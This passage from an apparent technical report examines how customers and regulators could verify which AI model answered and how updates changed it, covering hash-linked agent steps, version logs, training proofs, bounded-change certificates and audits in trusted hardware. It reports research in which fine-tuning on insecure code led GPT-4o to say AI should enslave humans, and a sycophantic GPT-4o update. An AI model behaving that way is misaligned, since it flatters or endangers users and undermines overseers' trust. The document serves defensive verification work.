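A root identifies the weights much better, since a matching root shows that they are identical, but it can be too strict. Take the toy model with weights 3, 8, 1 and 6, whose root is 125. If the provider stores the second pair before the first and adjusts the program to match, the model computes the same answers, but the root becomes 349. Converting the file or dividing the weights among chips differently can also change the root, so a different root doesn't show that the model behaves differently.

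For most purposes, an identity should include the root of the weights, a commitment to the configuration and the time the provider used them. The identity of an assistant with memory also needs to include the state from which the assistant started.

### Linking the steps of a long run

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its state is everything it carries from one step to the next, including the conversation, its earlier reasoning, its notes and the files it is editing. Each step has two parts:

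yₜ = F(W, c, sₜ₋₁, rₜ)

sₜ = G(sₜ₋₁, yₜ, oₜ)

The model reads the old state s and produces an output y. A program then uses an update rule G to combine s, y and any tool result o into the new state. An ordinary certificate shows only that the output is correct for the state the model received, not that the previous step produced that state.

Suppose an agent checks the suspicious invoice in three steps. It notes that the bank account has changed, confirms the amount, and then decides whether to pay. If the note disappears before the third step, the agent may approve the payment. All three certificates would still be valid, because the model did approve the payment based on what it read.

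To prevent this, each certificate can include hashes of the state before and after its step. Suppose the toy hash starts at 0 and the records of the first two steps have the values 312 and 745. Combining 0 with 312 gives 413, and combining 413 with 745 gives 241, so step 3 must start from 241. If the note from step 1 is missing, the state contains only the second record, and combining 0 with 745 gives 960. The verifier sees that step 2 ended at 241 and step 3 began at 960, so the state changed in between.

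The link must allow for legitimate changes. Long-running agents often have to shorten or delete old text, and Claude Code's developers meant to delete old reasoning after an idle hour. The certificate should therefore show that the new state follows from the old one by an agreed rule. If the rule had allowed one deletion after each idle period, the Claude Code bug would have broken the chain at the second deletion. But if Anthropic had committed to the faulty program as the rule, every step would have followed it and the chain would have passed verification. The rule therefore has to be a separate description of what the program should do.

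Some services already keep partial links for other reasons. When one of its models declines a request and another answers, Anthropic stores a hash of the conversation and the name of the model that answered, so that later turns can go straight to that model. It keeps this record for about an hour and doesn't offer it as evidence. The API also uses a marker between the two models' text to check the reasoning around it, and can reject a conversation if someone has moved the marker.

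The customer must receive each hash before the next step begins. Otherwise a provider that disliked the agent's final result could return to an earlier step, run the agent again from there and certify only the second attempt. If the model's weights change during the run, the state has to include them, and the update rule has to cover the training.

Proving such a run cryptographically is not yet feasible for long tasks. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. If every step reads the whole history and has its own proof, the proofs cover about 5 million tokens in total. If the history only grows, a single proof over the finished transcript could cover every output in one pass, but it would still cover 100,000 tokens, about six times the most Sable has handled. Deleting or summarising earlier text rules out the single pass, since later steps then read a different history.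 Signed receipts from trusted hardware could link the steps today with little overhead, for customers willing to trust the chip and the program that updates the state.

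## How could an update itself be certified?

A new root shows that a model's weights have changed, but not how the provider changed them or by how much. The provider could commit to every new version and keep a public record of them all. It could also prove how it trained the new weights, or that they differ from the old ones by no more than an agreed limit.

### Publishing every version

A version log is a public, append-only list of the commitments a provider has used and when it used them. Each certificate points to an entry in the log. In November, the software company's customer could look up the entry for the March security review and see whether the provider had since replaced that version of the model.

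The strongest argument for a log is that it works whatever caused the change. A scheduled update, a round of training on users' ratings and a new system prompt each produce a new entry, as long as entries cover the configuration as well as the weights. The provider doesn't have to reveal its data or training methods. A log would also be useful to people who want proofs about an update, because those proofs need trustworthy commitments to the old and new weights.

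Append-only means the provider can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. A chain of hashes like the one that links an agent's steps makes this possible. With the toy hash, a first entry of 125 gives 380, and adding a second entry of 308 gives 237. A customer who saved the value 380 can later ask for the new entries and repeat the calculation. If the provider has secretly replaced the first entry, the result won't match the provider's latest value.

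A dishonest provider could instead show two customers different histories. Suppose it tells Anna that the second version's root is 308 and tells Ben that it is 710. Anna's log then has the value 237 and Ben's has 955. If the provider adds a third version with the root 512 to both logs, Anna's value becomes 982 and Ben's becomes 548. With a real hash function, the two logs will never agree again, so the provider has to keep Anna and Ben from comparing them for as long as the service runs.

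People can detect the deception only by comparing the values. Independent witnesses could do this by signing each new value and refusing to sign a second history. Customers could then reject any log without enough signatures. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

Even if everyone sees the same log, a provider could list a special version in it and serve that version to one person without anyone else knowing who received it. Each entry should therefore state which customers or what share of traffic the version is for. During a gradual release, the log has to show two versions in use at once.

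### What new commitments cost

Adding a line to a log takes almost no computing, but preparing the commitment for that line can take much more. The table estimates commitment time for three patterns of updates, using FlashProve's figure of 39 minutes per commitment for a model with 400 billion parameters.

| Pattern of updates | Commitments | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| One version a week | 1 a week | 39 minutes a week, or 0.4% of the machine's time |
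| One version every two hours | 12 a day | 7.8 hours a day, or 32.5% |
| 10,000 customer versions, each committed whole | 10,000 | 6,500 hours, or 271 days |

Weekly updates are therefore easy to certify. A model that changes every two hours would keep one machine busy for a third of the day, which a large company could afford. But the company would have to either delay each version by 39 minutes or serve it without a finished commitment during that time. A client checking every version would also have to download 6.5 MB each time, or 78 MB a day.

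Heavy use adds to the work because, as Infobae notes, a commitment runs out after about 16 million requests. Each version of Cursor's editing model handled more than that, so a provider that proved every answer would need two or three commitments per version. If it proved one answer in a hundred, one commitment would be enough.

These figures come from Anthropic's own report, which Song notes has not been peer reviewed. The commitments in Song's design can be reused indefinitely, but they take longer to make. Committing to a 4-billion-parameter model took 655 seconds on a different GPU. At the same rate, a 400-billion-parameter model would take about 18 hours, which is fast enough for weekly updates but not for updates every two hours.

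When an update changes only a few weights, a provider using a plain Merkle tree can commit to the new model by recomputing only the hashes above those weights. Proof systems lose most of this advantage because they first extend the weights with an error-correcting code. In the earlier example, the weights 3 and 8 gave the values 3, 11, 19 and 27. Changing the 8 to 9 gives 3, 12, 21 and 30, so one changed weight alters three of the four values.

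Committing to adapters separately could save much more time. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than the 16.8 million in the full matrix. If every matrix had these dimensions and the time fell in proportion, a commitment would take about 18 seconds instead of 39 minutes, and commitments for 10,000 customers would take 51 hours instead of 6,500.

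That estimate ignores fixed overhead, such as starting each job. The proof of each answer must also cover the adapter, so the provider would have to prove that it multiplied the input by both the base matrix and the adapter, then added the results. The adapter's share of this work is small.

### Proving how the provider made the weights

Customers can't tell from a version log where the new weights came from. A proof of training would show that the provider started from a known model, used the data it had committed to and followed a declared procedure. This could matter to a hospital that forbids training on patient records, or to a company that pays a provider to fine-tune a model and never sees the weights.

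Training consists of many small steps. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, which is currently 3. For the input 2 it predicts 6, but the correct answer is 7. The training program calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. For the squared error, this is 2 × (6 − 7) × 2 = −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program subtracts 0.1 × (−4) from the weight, which becomes 3.4. A proof of this step would show that 3.4 follows from the old weight, the example and the learning rate. A provider that secretly used a learning rate of 0.2 would get 3.8 and could not prove that this result follows from a rate of 0.1.

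*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to training adapters. Before training, the provider publishes a hash of the starting weights, a Merkle root over the training examples, and a hash of a document that lists the data sources, learning rates and other settings. Each example's entry in the tree also records its source and licence.

The provider must also use the examples as promised. If a dataset contains 10,000 examples and 100 of them teach the model to flatter, a provider that trains only on those 100 is still using data it committed to. To prevent this, the public version of the scheme uses a shared seed to determine which examples enter each batch, and an auditor can recompute the list. In the private version, the provider proves that the examples belong to the dataset without revealing which ones it used. It can also prove that it respected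 quotas, such as a limit of 5 per cent on medical examples.

Each step's proof covers the model's prediction, the gradient and the change to the adapter. It also contains hashes of the model before and after the step, which link the steps so that the provider can't skip one or insert another. The provider then folds the proofs together, first into one for each pass through the data and then into one for the whole run. The final proof is 4.1 MB, and a laptop can check it in 0.18 seconds.

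Producing the proofs takes much longer. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds per training step for rank-8 adapters and 31.2 seconds for rank 16. At these speeds, one prover would need 47 or 87 hours for a run of 10,000 steps, though several machines could prove different steps at the same time. The arithmetic needed for the proofs also raised perplexity by 2 to 3 per cent.

The reported speeds are hard to interpret because the results don't give the size of the model. The described setup uses batches of 64 examples, each padded to 2,048 tokens. If each proof covered a full batch, the prover would process about 7,800 tokens per second, or 70 times as many as FlashProve, even though training requires more computation per token than answering. That speed seems plausible only if the model was very small. Otherwise, each proof probably covered only part of a batch.

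*VeriLoRA* (2025) reports much slower speeds. Proving one adapter-training step on a single example took 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter one. A thousand such steps on the larger model would take nearly three days. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a comparison of proof systems, puts the overhead of proving at about 1,000 times an ordinary training step.

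These costs have led some researchers to prove only the result of training. In *zkLLMPoT*, the provider commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test material. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the prototype took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers. The auditor learns how the new version did on the test but nothing about its training.

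### Replaying parts of the training in trusted hardware

AFTUNE uses trusted hardware to check fine-tuning, rather than cryptographic proofs of the training steps. Jin, Zhang and colleagues designed it for customers who supply the training data and settings but never receive the weights (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026).

The provider trains on its ordinary GPUs and divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. It saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks to check. A trusted execution environment on the provider's processor loads the saved numbers, repeats the computation and compares the results, allowing for rounding. The weights never leave the provider, and the environment needs memory for only one block at a time. The same method can check answers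 from the finished model.

Jin and colleagues report low overhead in tests of both adapters and full fine-tuning on several open models. The customer has to trust the hardware, and the design does not address attacks on it.

More generally, a provider can ruin a training run in very few blocks. Suppose a model has 32 layers and trains for 300 steps, and each block covers four layers and three steps, making 800 blocks. A provider could train honestly for 150 steps, replace all the weights, and continue honestly from the replacements. Only the eight blocks where the replacement happened would be wrong. A customer who checked 60 random blocks would have about a 46 per cent chance of catching this, and would need to check about 250 for a 95 per cent chance.

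Jin and colleagues also describe a simpler test called vTune, which plants unusual examples in the training data and later checks whether the model learned them. According to their paper, it detects only providers that skip the fine-tuning altogether.

| Source | What the check covers | Model size | Reported cost | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues | Every step of adapter training | Not given with the results | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | Preprint |
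| *VeriLoRA* | Single steps of adapter training | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds per step | Preprint |
| Jin and colleagues | Sampled blocks of any fine-tuning | Several open models | Low training overhead, plus the replayed blocks | Preprint |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The finished model's score on a test | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds for the covered operations | Preprint |

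Even a perfect proof of training would not show that the updated model behaves well. The sycophantic GPT-4o update came from OpenAI's intended training process, so OpenAI could have proved that it carried out every step correctly and still released the same model. A proof of training is most useful when the customer knows what data and settings to expect, as with paid fine-tuning. It is less useful for a provider's own updates, because customers rarely know enough to judge the declared procedure.

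### Proving that the change stayed within a limit

A customer may not care how the provider trained the new weights as long as the model stays close to one that experts have examined. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proposes certificates to show this closeness. Its title page lists it in the proceedings of CCS '26, a computer security conference.

The certificate concerns the difference between the two sets of weights:

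Δ = W* − W₀

An update turns the trusted base model W₀ into a new model W*. A policy limits the change Δ for each part of the model. For example, it might forbid any change to some layers and allow only small adapters in others. The provider then proves that the committed weights obey the policy, and the verifier can check the proof without the weights or the training data.

One kind of limit restricts how many weights may change. Suppose the weights 3, 8, 1 and 6 become 3, 8, 2 and 6, and the provider claims that it only added 1 to the third. The verifier picks random multipliers, say 5, 2, 7 and 4. The weighted sum is 62 for the old weights and 69 for the new weights. The difference of 7 matches the claimed change of 1 times the third multiplier, 7. If the provider had also changed the first weight from 3 to 4, the difference would be 12, which doesn't match the claim. The provider can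 prove this without revealing which weights it changed.

Another limit restricts the rank of Δ, which is the number of simple patterns needed to build it. A rank-one change is a column multiplied by a row. The column (2, 3) and the row (1, 2), for instance, give a matrix with the rows (2, 4) and (3, 6). To test this, we turn the matrix into a polynomial:

2 + 4Y + 3X + 6XY = (2 + 3X)(1 + 2Y)

The provider commits to both sides before the verifier draws a random point. If that point is X = 4 and Y = 5, both sides equal 154. If the last entry were 7 instead of 6, the left side would be 174, and no choice of one column and one row could match it at every point. For a rank-16 change, the provider reveals two numbers for each of the 16 patterns and one for each version of the matrix, or 34 in total, even if the matrix has 16.8 million entries.

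The last kind of limit is on the overall size of the change. One measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If four weights change by 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0, the norm is √0.14, or about 0.37. The verifier chooses a random plus or minus sign for each weight, and the provider proves that the signed sum of the changes stays below a threshold. With the signs +, −, + and +, the sum is 0.6. The squared sum averages exactly 0.14 over all possible choices of signs, which is the square of the norm, so repeated sums give information about the norm.

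Shang and Chen tested all three kinds of limit on a 7-billion-parameter model. The combined proof was 3.8 MB and took 8.2 minutes to produce and 0.31 seconds to check. A single part of the model takes 5 to 14 milliseconds to check, so a verifier working one part at a time could check at most 62 parts in 0.31 seconds. The proof combines thousands of parts, so the verifier must check many of them together.

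Checking a proof would be quick enough for ordinary customers, but producing one for the largest models would be harder. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a proof for a 400-billion-parameter model would take nearly eight hours on the same hardware. Shang and Chen describe models with 70 billion parameters or more as an engineering challenge.

### Where the limits are weaker than they look

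The test of overall size needs to be corrected. Its threshold must be well above the permitted norm, or updates within the limit would often fail by chance. With 100 random sums and a one-in-a-billion chance of a false alarm, Shang and Chen's formula gives a threshold of about 7.2 times the permitted norm. An update 10 per cent over the limit would then almost always pass, although the paper reports that the test rejects such updates with near certainty. The proof also switches between the Frobenius norm and another measure of size, and the two can differ by a factor of 64 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Averaging the squares of several thousand random sums would measure the Frobenius norm much more accurately.

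Rounding can make an honest provider fail the rank test. Suppose an adapter would add (0.6, 1.2) to one row of a whole-number matrix and (0.9, 1.8) to the next. This change has rank one because the second row is 1.5 times the first. If the provider stores the new weights as whole numbers, the actual changes become (1, 1) and (1, 2), which have rank two. In a large matrix, rounding can push the rank far above the limit. The rank test is therefore better suited to adapters that the provider keeps separate from the base model.

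Limits on single updates also do little to limit the total change over time. Two rank-16 changes can combine into a rank-32 change. After 256 rank-16 changes, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns could have become any other matrix of that size. A model that changed every two hours would reach this point in about three weeks, even if every certificate were valid. Shang and Chen allow providers to chain certificates from one version to the next, but customers would also need a certificate that compares the latest version directly with the one that experts examined.

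Shang and Chen argue that short proofs of this kind require some structure in the permitted change, such as low rank. According to their theorem, if an update may alter up to a fixed share of the weights in any way, a proof secure even against a cheat with unlimited computing power must grow in proportion to the number of weights.

Their argument does not establish this. It assumes that the verifier has both sets of weights, but such a verifier could subtract one from the other and would need no proof. The paper also acknowledges that the theorem doesn't rule out short proofs that are secure against attackers with realistic computing power. A better practical reason for structure is that it reduces the resources the proofs need. Shang and Chen estimate that a general-purpose proof of the difference between two 7-billion-parameter models would exceed 1 GB.

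### Small changes with wide effects

The main objection to limits on weights is that customers care about behaviour, and a small change to the weights can have a disproportionate effect on what a model does. Shang and Chen acknowledge this and recommend behavioural tests as well.

For example, suppose a model refuses a request when a score is above zero, and the score adds up 10,000 inputs, each equal to 1 and multiplied by its own weight. Lowering every weight by 0.01 lowers the score by 100, because the small changes all act in the same direction. That could turn a firm refusal into an answer, even though the norm of the change is only 1, the square root of 10,000 × 0.0001.

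Experiments suggest that the problem is real. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

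Turner, Soligo and colleagues got a similar effect from a single rank-one adapter in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Any policy that allows rank-16 changes would also allow this one. The result weakens Shang and Chen's argument that harmful changes usually need a larger norm, a higher rank or more altered weights than ordinary fine-tuning. The argument may hold for some attacks, but a customer can't rely on it.

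A large change in the weights can also be harmless. Reordering the weights can leave the answers unchanged, but the new version could exceed the limit because nearly every position holds a different number.

A certificate of bounded change can still rule out some serious kinds of fraud. A provider could not obtain a valid certificate after replacing the model with an unrelated one or rewriting layers that the policy protects. Such certificates would suit a fine-tuning service that promises to leave most of the model unchanged, but they are poor evidence that an updated model is as safe as the old one.

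### What each method reveals

All of these methods can keep the weights secret in principle, but they reveal different things about the provider's business.

| Method | What outsiders learn | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Version log | When versions change, and how many there are | Weights, data and training method |
| Proof of training | The base model's hash, the training settings and any data quotas | Weights, gradients and individual examples |
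| Replay in trusted hardware | Hashes, and whether the chosen blocks passed | Weights, though the customer knows the data |
| Limit on the change | Which parts may change, and by how much | Weights, data and the exact changes |

A log of customer versions could reveal how many customers a provider has and how often each one retrains. Song's design does not hide when the provider updates a model. Publishing training settings would harm many companies more than these disclosures, because competitors could copy the settings.

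The rank test also leaks a little more than Shang and Chen claim. It reveals true values of the polynomials that describe the change, and each polynomial for a matrix with 4,096 rows has 4,096 unknown numbers. Someone who collected 4,096 proofs of the same change, each at a different random point, could solve for all of those numbers. One proof per update reveals very little, and random masking could prevent even that leak.

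Frequent updates don't necessarily protect a provider whose proofs leak information about the model's weights. If two versions differ only by a small adapter, an outsider could combine what leaks from both, since the adapter adds few unknown numbers. Solberg leaves a zero-knowledge version of Sable to future work.

### Changes that none of these methods covers

Proofs of training and limits on change apply only to the weights. A version log that covers the configuration would record a new system prompt, safety filter or reasoning budget, but a hiding commitment to the new prompt would not show whether it was better or worse than the old one.

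Changes to an assistant's memory, or to the web pages and documents it reads, do not produce a new version. The provider could commit to each user's memory after every conversation, but a public log of those commitments would show when each person used the service.

These methods also don't detect faults in the program that prepares the requests, such as the Claude Code bug. They don't detect faults in the serving software either, if the provider commits to the faulty program as the official version.

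A model that learned from every message would change too quickly for all of these methods. With FlashProve, the provider would still be preparing the commitment to one version 39 minutes later, after many newer versions had answered customers. The provider would have to keep the weights fixed for a while, or certify the rule that changes them as part of each answer. Proving even one training step on a 13-billion-parameter model currently takes about four minutes.

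## Does an evaluation of one version carry over to the next?

A customer who can prove which model answered still doesn't know whether that model is safe or good at its job. A provider can commit to worthless weights, as in the Hollow-LLM attack. Sceptics conclude that proof of identity is of little use to someone who cares about safety. Supporters reply that without it, nobody can tell whether a safety test applies to the model customers get.

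Suppose evaluators find that the named model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 replies, and that a cheaper model does so in 50. If the provider secretly sends one request in ten to the cheaper model, customers get dangerous advice in 5.9 of every 1,000 replies (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50). A certificate rules out the cheaper model, so customers can rely on the evaluators' figure of 1. The certificate would not help them estimate the risk if nobody had tested the named model. Its usefulness therefore depends on how good the evaluation is and whether it still applies.

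### Linking a test score to an answer

The certificate for the software company's security review in March contains the root of the weights used to write the review. If an evaluator has published the same root with a result, such as "found 85 of 100 planted security flaws", the customer can connect that result to the review. The customer should get the evaluator's root from the evaluator or a public log, not from the provider.

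The evaluator also needs to know which weights produced the test answers. One who tests a closed model through an API is in the same position as any other customer. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, solve this with short zero-knowledge proofs. The provider runs its secret model on a public test and publishes, for each question,

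(xᵢ, f(xᵢ), πᵢ, H(W))

where xᵢ is the question, f(xᵢ) the model's answer, πᵢ the proof and H(W) the hash of the weights. Anyone can check the proofs, confirm that the hash is always the same, and mark the answers. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that weights with this hash produced it. Since the hash covers only the weights, the provider could still serve the model with a different system prompt from the one in the test.

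Publishing every answer lets outsiders look for problems that an overall score hides. Suppose a face-recognition model is right for 95 per cent of the 80 faces from one group and 70 per cent of the 20 faces from another. Its overall score is 90 per cent, which doesn't reveal the gap between the groups. But competitors could use the published answers to train a copy of the model, so South and colleagues describe an alternative to publishing them, in which a further proof shows only that the answers produce the stated score.

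Their tests covered small models.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| nanoGPT, a small modern language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |

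For a language model, one output is one token. At the proving speed reported for nanoGPT, proving the results of a test with 14,000 multiple-choice questions would take one machine 450 days. Newer systems are much faster. At FlashProve's reported speed, proving the same test on a model with 400 billion parameters would take one GPU about 36 hours, if each question had up to 1,024 tokens. The score would apply to the integer version of the model, so the provider would have to serve that version too. Tests with long answers remain harder to prove. If the model writes code, for example, a proof that keeps the code secret must also show what happened when the code ran.

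For short-answer tests, the quality of the test is becoming a bigger problem than the computation needed for a proof. A provider can train its model on public test questions and earn a genuine score that means little. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

### Audits inside trusted hardware

An auditor can stop a provider from training on the test by keeping the questions secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted hardware to hide the questions from the provider and the model's weights from the auditor. Both send their material encrypted to an attested environment, which runs the test and releases one overall result. A signed statement in a public log contains this result and the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

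When a user later sends a prompt, a protected environment fetches the statement from the log and checks the hash of its loaded model against it. If the hashes don't match, it stops. Otherwise it answers and signs a second statement linking the model, prompt, reply and audit result. A user who receives a harmful reply can show the second statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court to prove that an audited model was driving.

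The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on four processor cores of an Amazon server, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an ordinary GPU server, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor that has no protection switched on, so much of the extra cost comes from doing without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about 5 times on GPUs that support attestation. Others have measured losses of under 20 per cent on such GPUs, which suggests that the overhead could be lower.

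Everyone has to trust the company that provides the hardware, in this case Amazon. Repeating the audit on several companies' hardware would let each user choose which company to trust, but a flaw in any one company's hardware could leak the weights and the questions.

### How an update breaks the link

An updated model has a new hash, so this system would not load it until someone had audited it. That is the safe choice, but it would also block a harmless change of file format.

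Schnabl and colleagues needed an exception for their own prototype because memory limits led them to audit a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits. Their protocol lets the protected environment compress the model and sign a statement that the copy came from the original. The provider may then serve the original and treat the audit of the copy as an approximation. They suggest the same step could cover fine-tuning.

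Such a statement proves where a model came from, but not that it behaves the same way. In their own tests, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of MMLU's exam questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9 per cent, though the two also ran with different context lengths. The shares of toxic replies were close, at 2.4 and 2.6 per cent, a difference of about one reply across 500 prompts, but a test of this size is too small to rule out a meaningful change. If an update raised the share of harmful replies from 2 to 3 per cent, comparing 500 replies from each version would detect the increase only about one time in six. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 3,800 replies from each.

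### A guarantee that carries over

Some guarantees about image classifiers can still hold after an update, and a formula gives how much of each guarantee remains. These guarantees come from randomized smoothing, a method that makes a classifier harder to fool with small changes to an image.

Suppose a classifier labels a photo "stop sign". Smoothing adds random noise to every pixel, asks the classifier for a label, repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common label. If at least a share p of the noisy copies get the label "stop sign", no change to the photo smaller than

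R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, 95 per cent of a bell curve lies below 1.645 standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. With σ = 0.5, the radius R is 0.82. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so an attacker could change 100 pixel values by 0.08 each and the label would stay the same.

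The guarantee works because changing the photo shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so a label that covers nearly all of one must also cover much of the other. In the worst case, a change of size s reduces the label's share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ)

In the example, a change of 0.5 leaves the label with at least 74 per cent of the copies. A change of 0.82 could reduce its share to 50 per cent, and another label might then win.

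Now suppose the provider updates the classifier, and the two versions disagree on at most a share d of the noisy copies. The new version can lose the label "stop sign" only on copies where the two disagree, so it must still give that label to at least p − d of them. The new radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p − d)

With d = 0.05, the share falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and the radius from 0.82 to 0.64, so the guarantee still covers most of the original radius.

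Ugare, Suresh and colleagues proved this result in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) and tested it on image classifiers that they compressed after training. Storing the weights in 8 bits gave an average bound on d of 0.009 for one network and 0.006 for another. Removing the smallest 10 per cent of the weights gave 0.010 and 0.008. In the stop-sign example, a d of 0.01 would reduce the radius only to 0.78.

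Measuring d still requires running the new version on noisy copies, but it takes fewer runs because a share near zero is easier to estimate than one near a half. According to Ugare and colleagues, estimating a share to within half a percentage point takes 41,500 samples if the share is 5 per cent and 216,900 if it is 50 per cent. In their best case, the time to certify 500 images fell from 2.91 hours to 0.71. With a larger network and larger images, the method saved about a fifth of the time. When they removed 20 per cent of the weights, it was sometimes slower than certifying the new version from scratch. The result is not certain, because p and d are both estimated from samples, but they set the confidence at 99.8 per cent.

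Repeated updates can reduce the guarantee to nothing. If each update changes 5 per cent of the labels and the provider adds up the changes, the radius reaches zero after nine updates. Measuring the disagreement between the original and the latest version directly usually gives a larger radius, because some changes cancel out.

### Why open-ended text is harder

Nothing comparable appears to exist for a chatbot's replies. Smoothing counts votes for a fixed list of labels, but no single long reply would win a majority. Two versions of a model would also give different replies almost every time, as FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original do, so the disagreement d would be close to 1 and p − d would be negative.

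The size of a change to a prompt is also hard to measure. Researchers have extended smoothing to inputs made of separate items, where the radius can be the number of items an attacker may change. By that measure, adding "not" to a request is a tiny change, although it reverses the meaning.

An evaluator could get around the variety of replies by having a judge label each one as harmful or harmless. For a fixed set of prompts, this gives a simple bound:

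harmful share of the new version ≤ harmful share of the old version + d

where d is the share of prompts on which the labels differ. If the old version gave harmful replies to 2 per cent of the prompts and 1 per cent of the labels changed, the new version's share is at most 3 per cent. But to measure d, the evaluator must run the new version on those prompts and judge its replies. By then the evaluator has tested the new version directly and doesn't need the bound. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test, whereas smoothing protects against any change within the radius, including one that an attacker has chosen carefully.

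### What the law does about changed systems

Regulators already have to decide when a changed AI system needs a new assessment. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. This is a documented check against the Act's requirements. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. An update qualifies if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance don't count.

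In practice, it is hard to tell which changes require a new assessment. CERRE describes a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. The retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications or lower the score needed for the shortlist, and the vendor might replace the underlying language model. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview. Whether they require a new assessment depends partly on how broadly the provider wrote the original one, so providers have an incentive to write it broadly.

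Another of CERRE's examples shows how a planned update to one system can harm another that nobody has changed. A hospital uses an AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and the ward's alarm system uses those scores to set the sensitivity of each patient's alarm. The vendor recalibrates the risk scores under a plan it declared in advance, which makes them more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was tested with the old scores and may now work less well. Certificates for the alarm system would still pass, because only its input has changed.

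Providers often test a new version on randomly selected users before releasing it to everyone. The Act exempts testing before release but not testing "in real-world conditions", and CERRE considers it unclear how these terms apply to such trials. Some users might therefore receive answers from a version that nobody has yet been required to assess.

General-purpose models come under separate rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Computing is relatively easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to behaviour. Training GPT-4o on the 6,000 examples of insecure code that made it misbehave on unrelated subjects would have needed only a tiny fraction of the threshold.

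The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices seek approval for changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application.

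| Rules | When a change has legal consequences | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The first assessment didn't foresee the change, and it affects compliance or the intended purpose | Duties begin in late 2027 or 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models modified by another company | The modification uses more than a third of the original training computing | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
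| US, AI medical devices | The change needs a new application and falls outside the approved plan | Final guidance, latest version August 2025 |

All three sets of rules are still developing. The Commission plans to issue guidance on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some concerned outside evaluations of general-purpose models and monitoring after release. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) records that the FDA, the US regulator, first finalised its guidance in December 2024. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

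Certificates could help regulators apply these rules, which depend heavily on providers reporting their own changes. A new root would reveal an update that the provider considered too minor to mention, but it wouldn't show whether the update was substantial. When a regulator approves a plan in advance, the provider could also commit to the acceptance test, then publish an attested score for each new version.

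### Testing every version or approving changes in advance

The main argument for testing every version is that nobody can reliably say which behaviour an update has left unchanged. Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, which CERRE cites, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification didn't affect. That rule works for a machine with a new safety guard but less well for a language model, as the insecure-code experiment showed.

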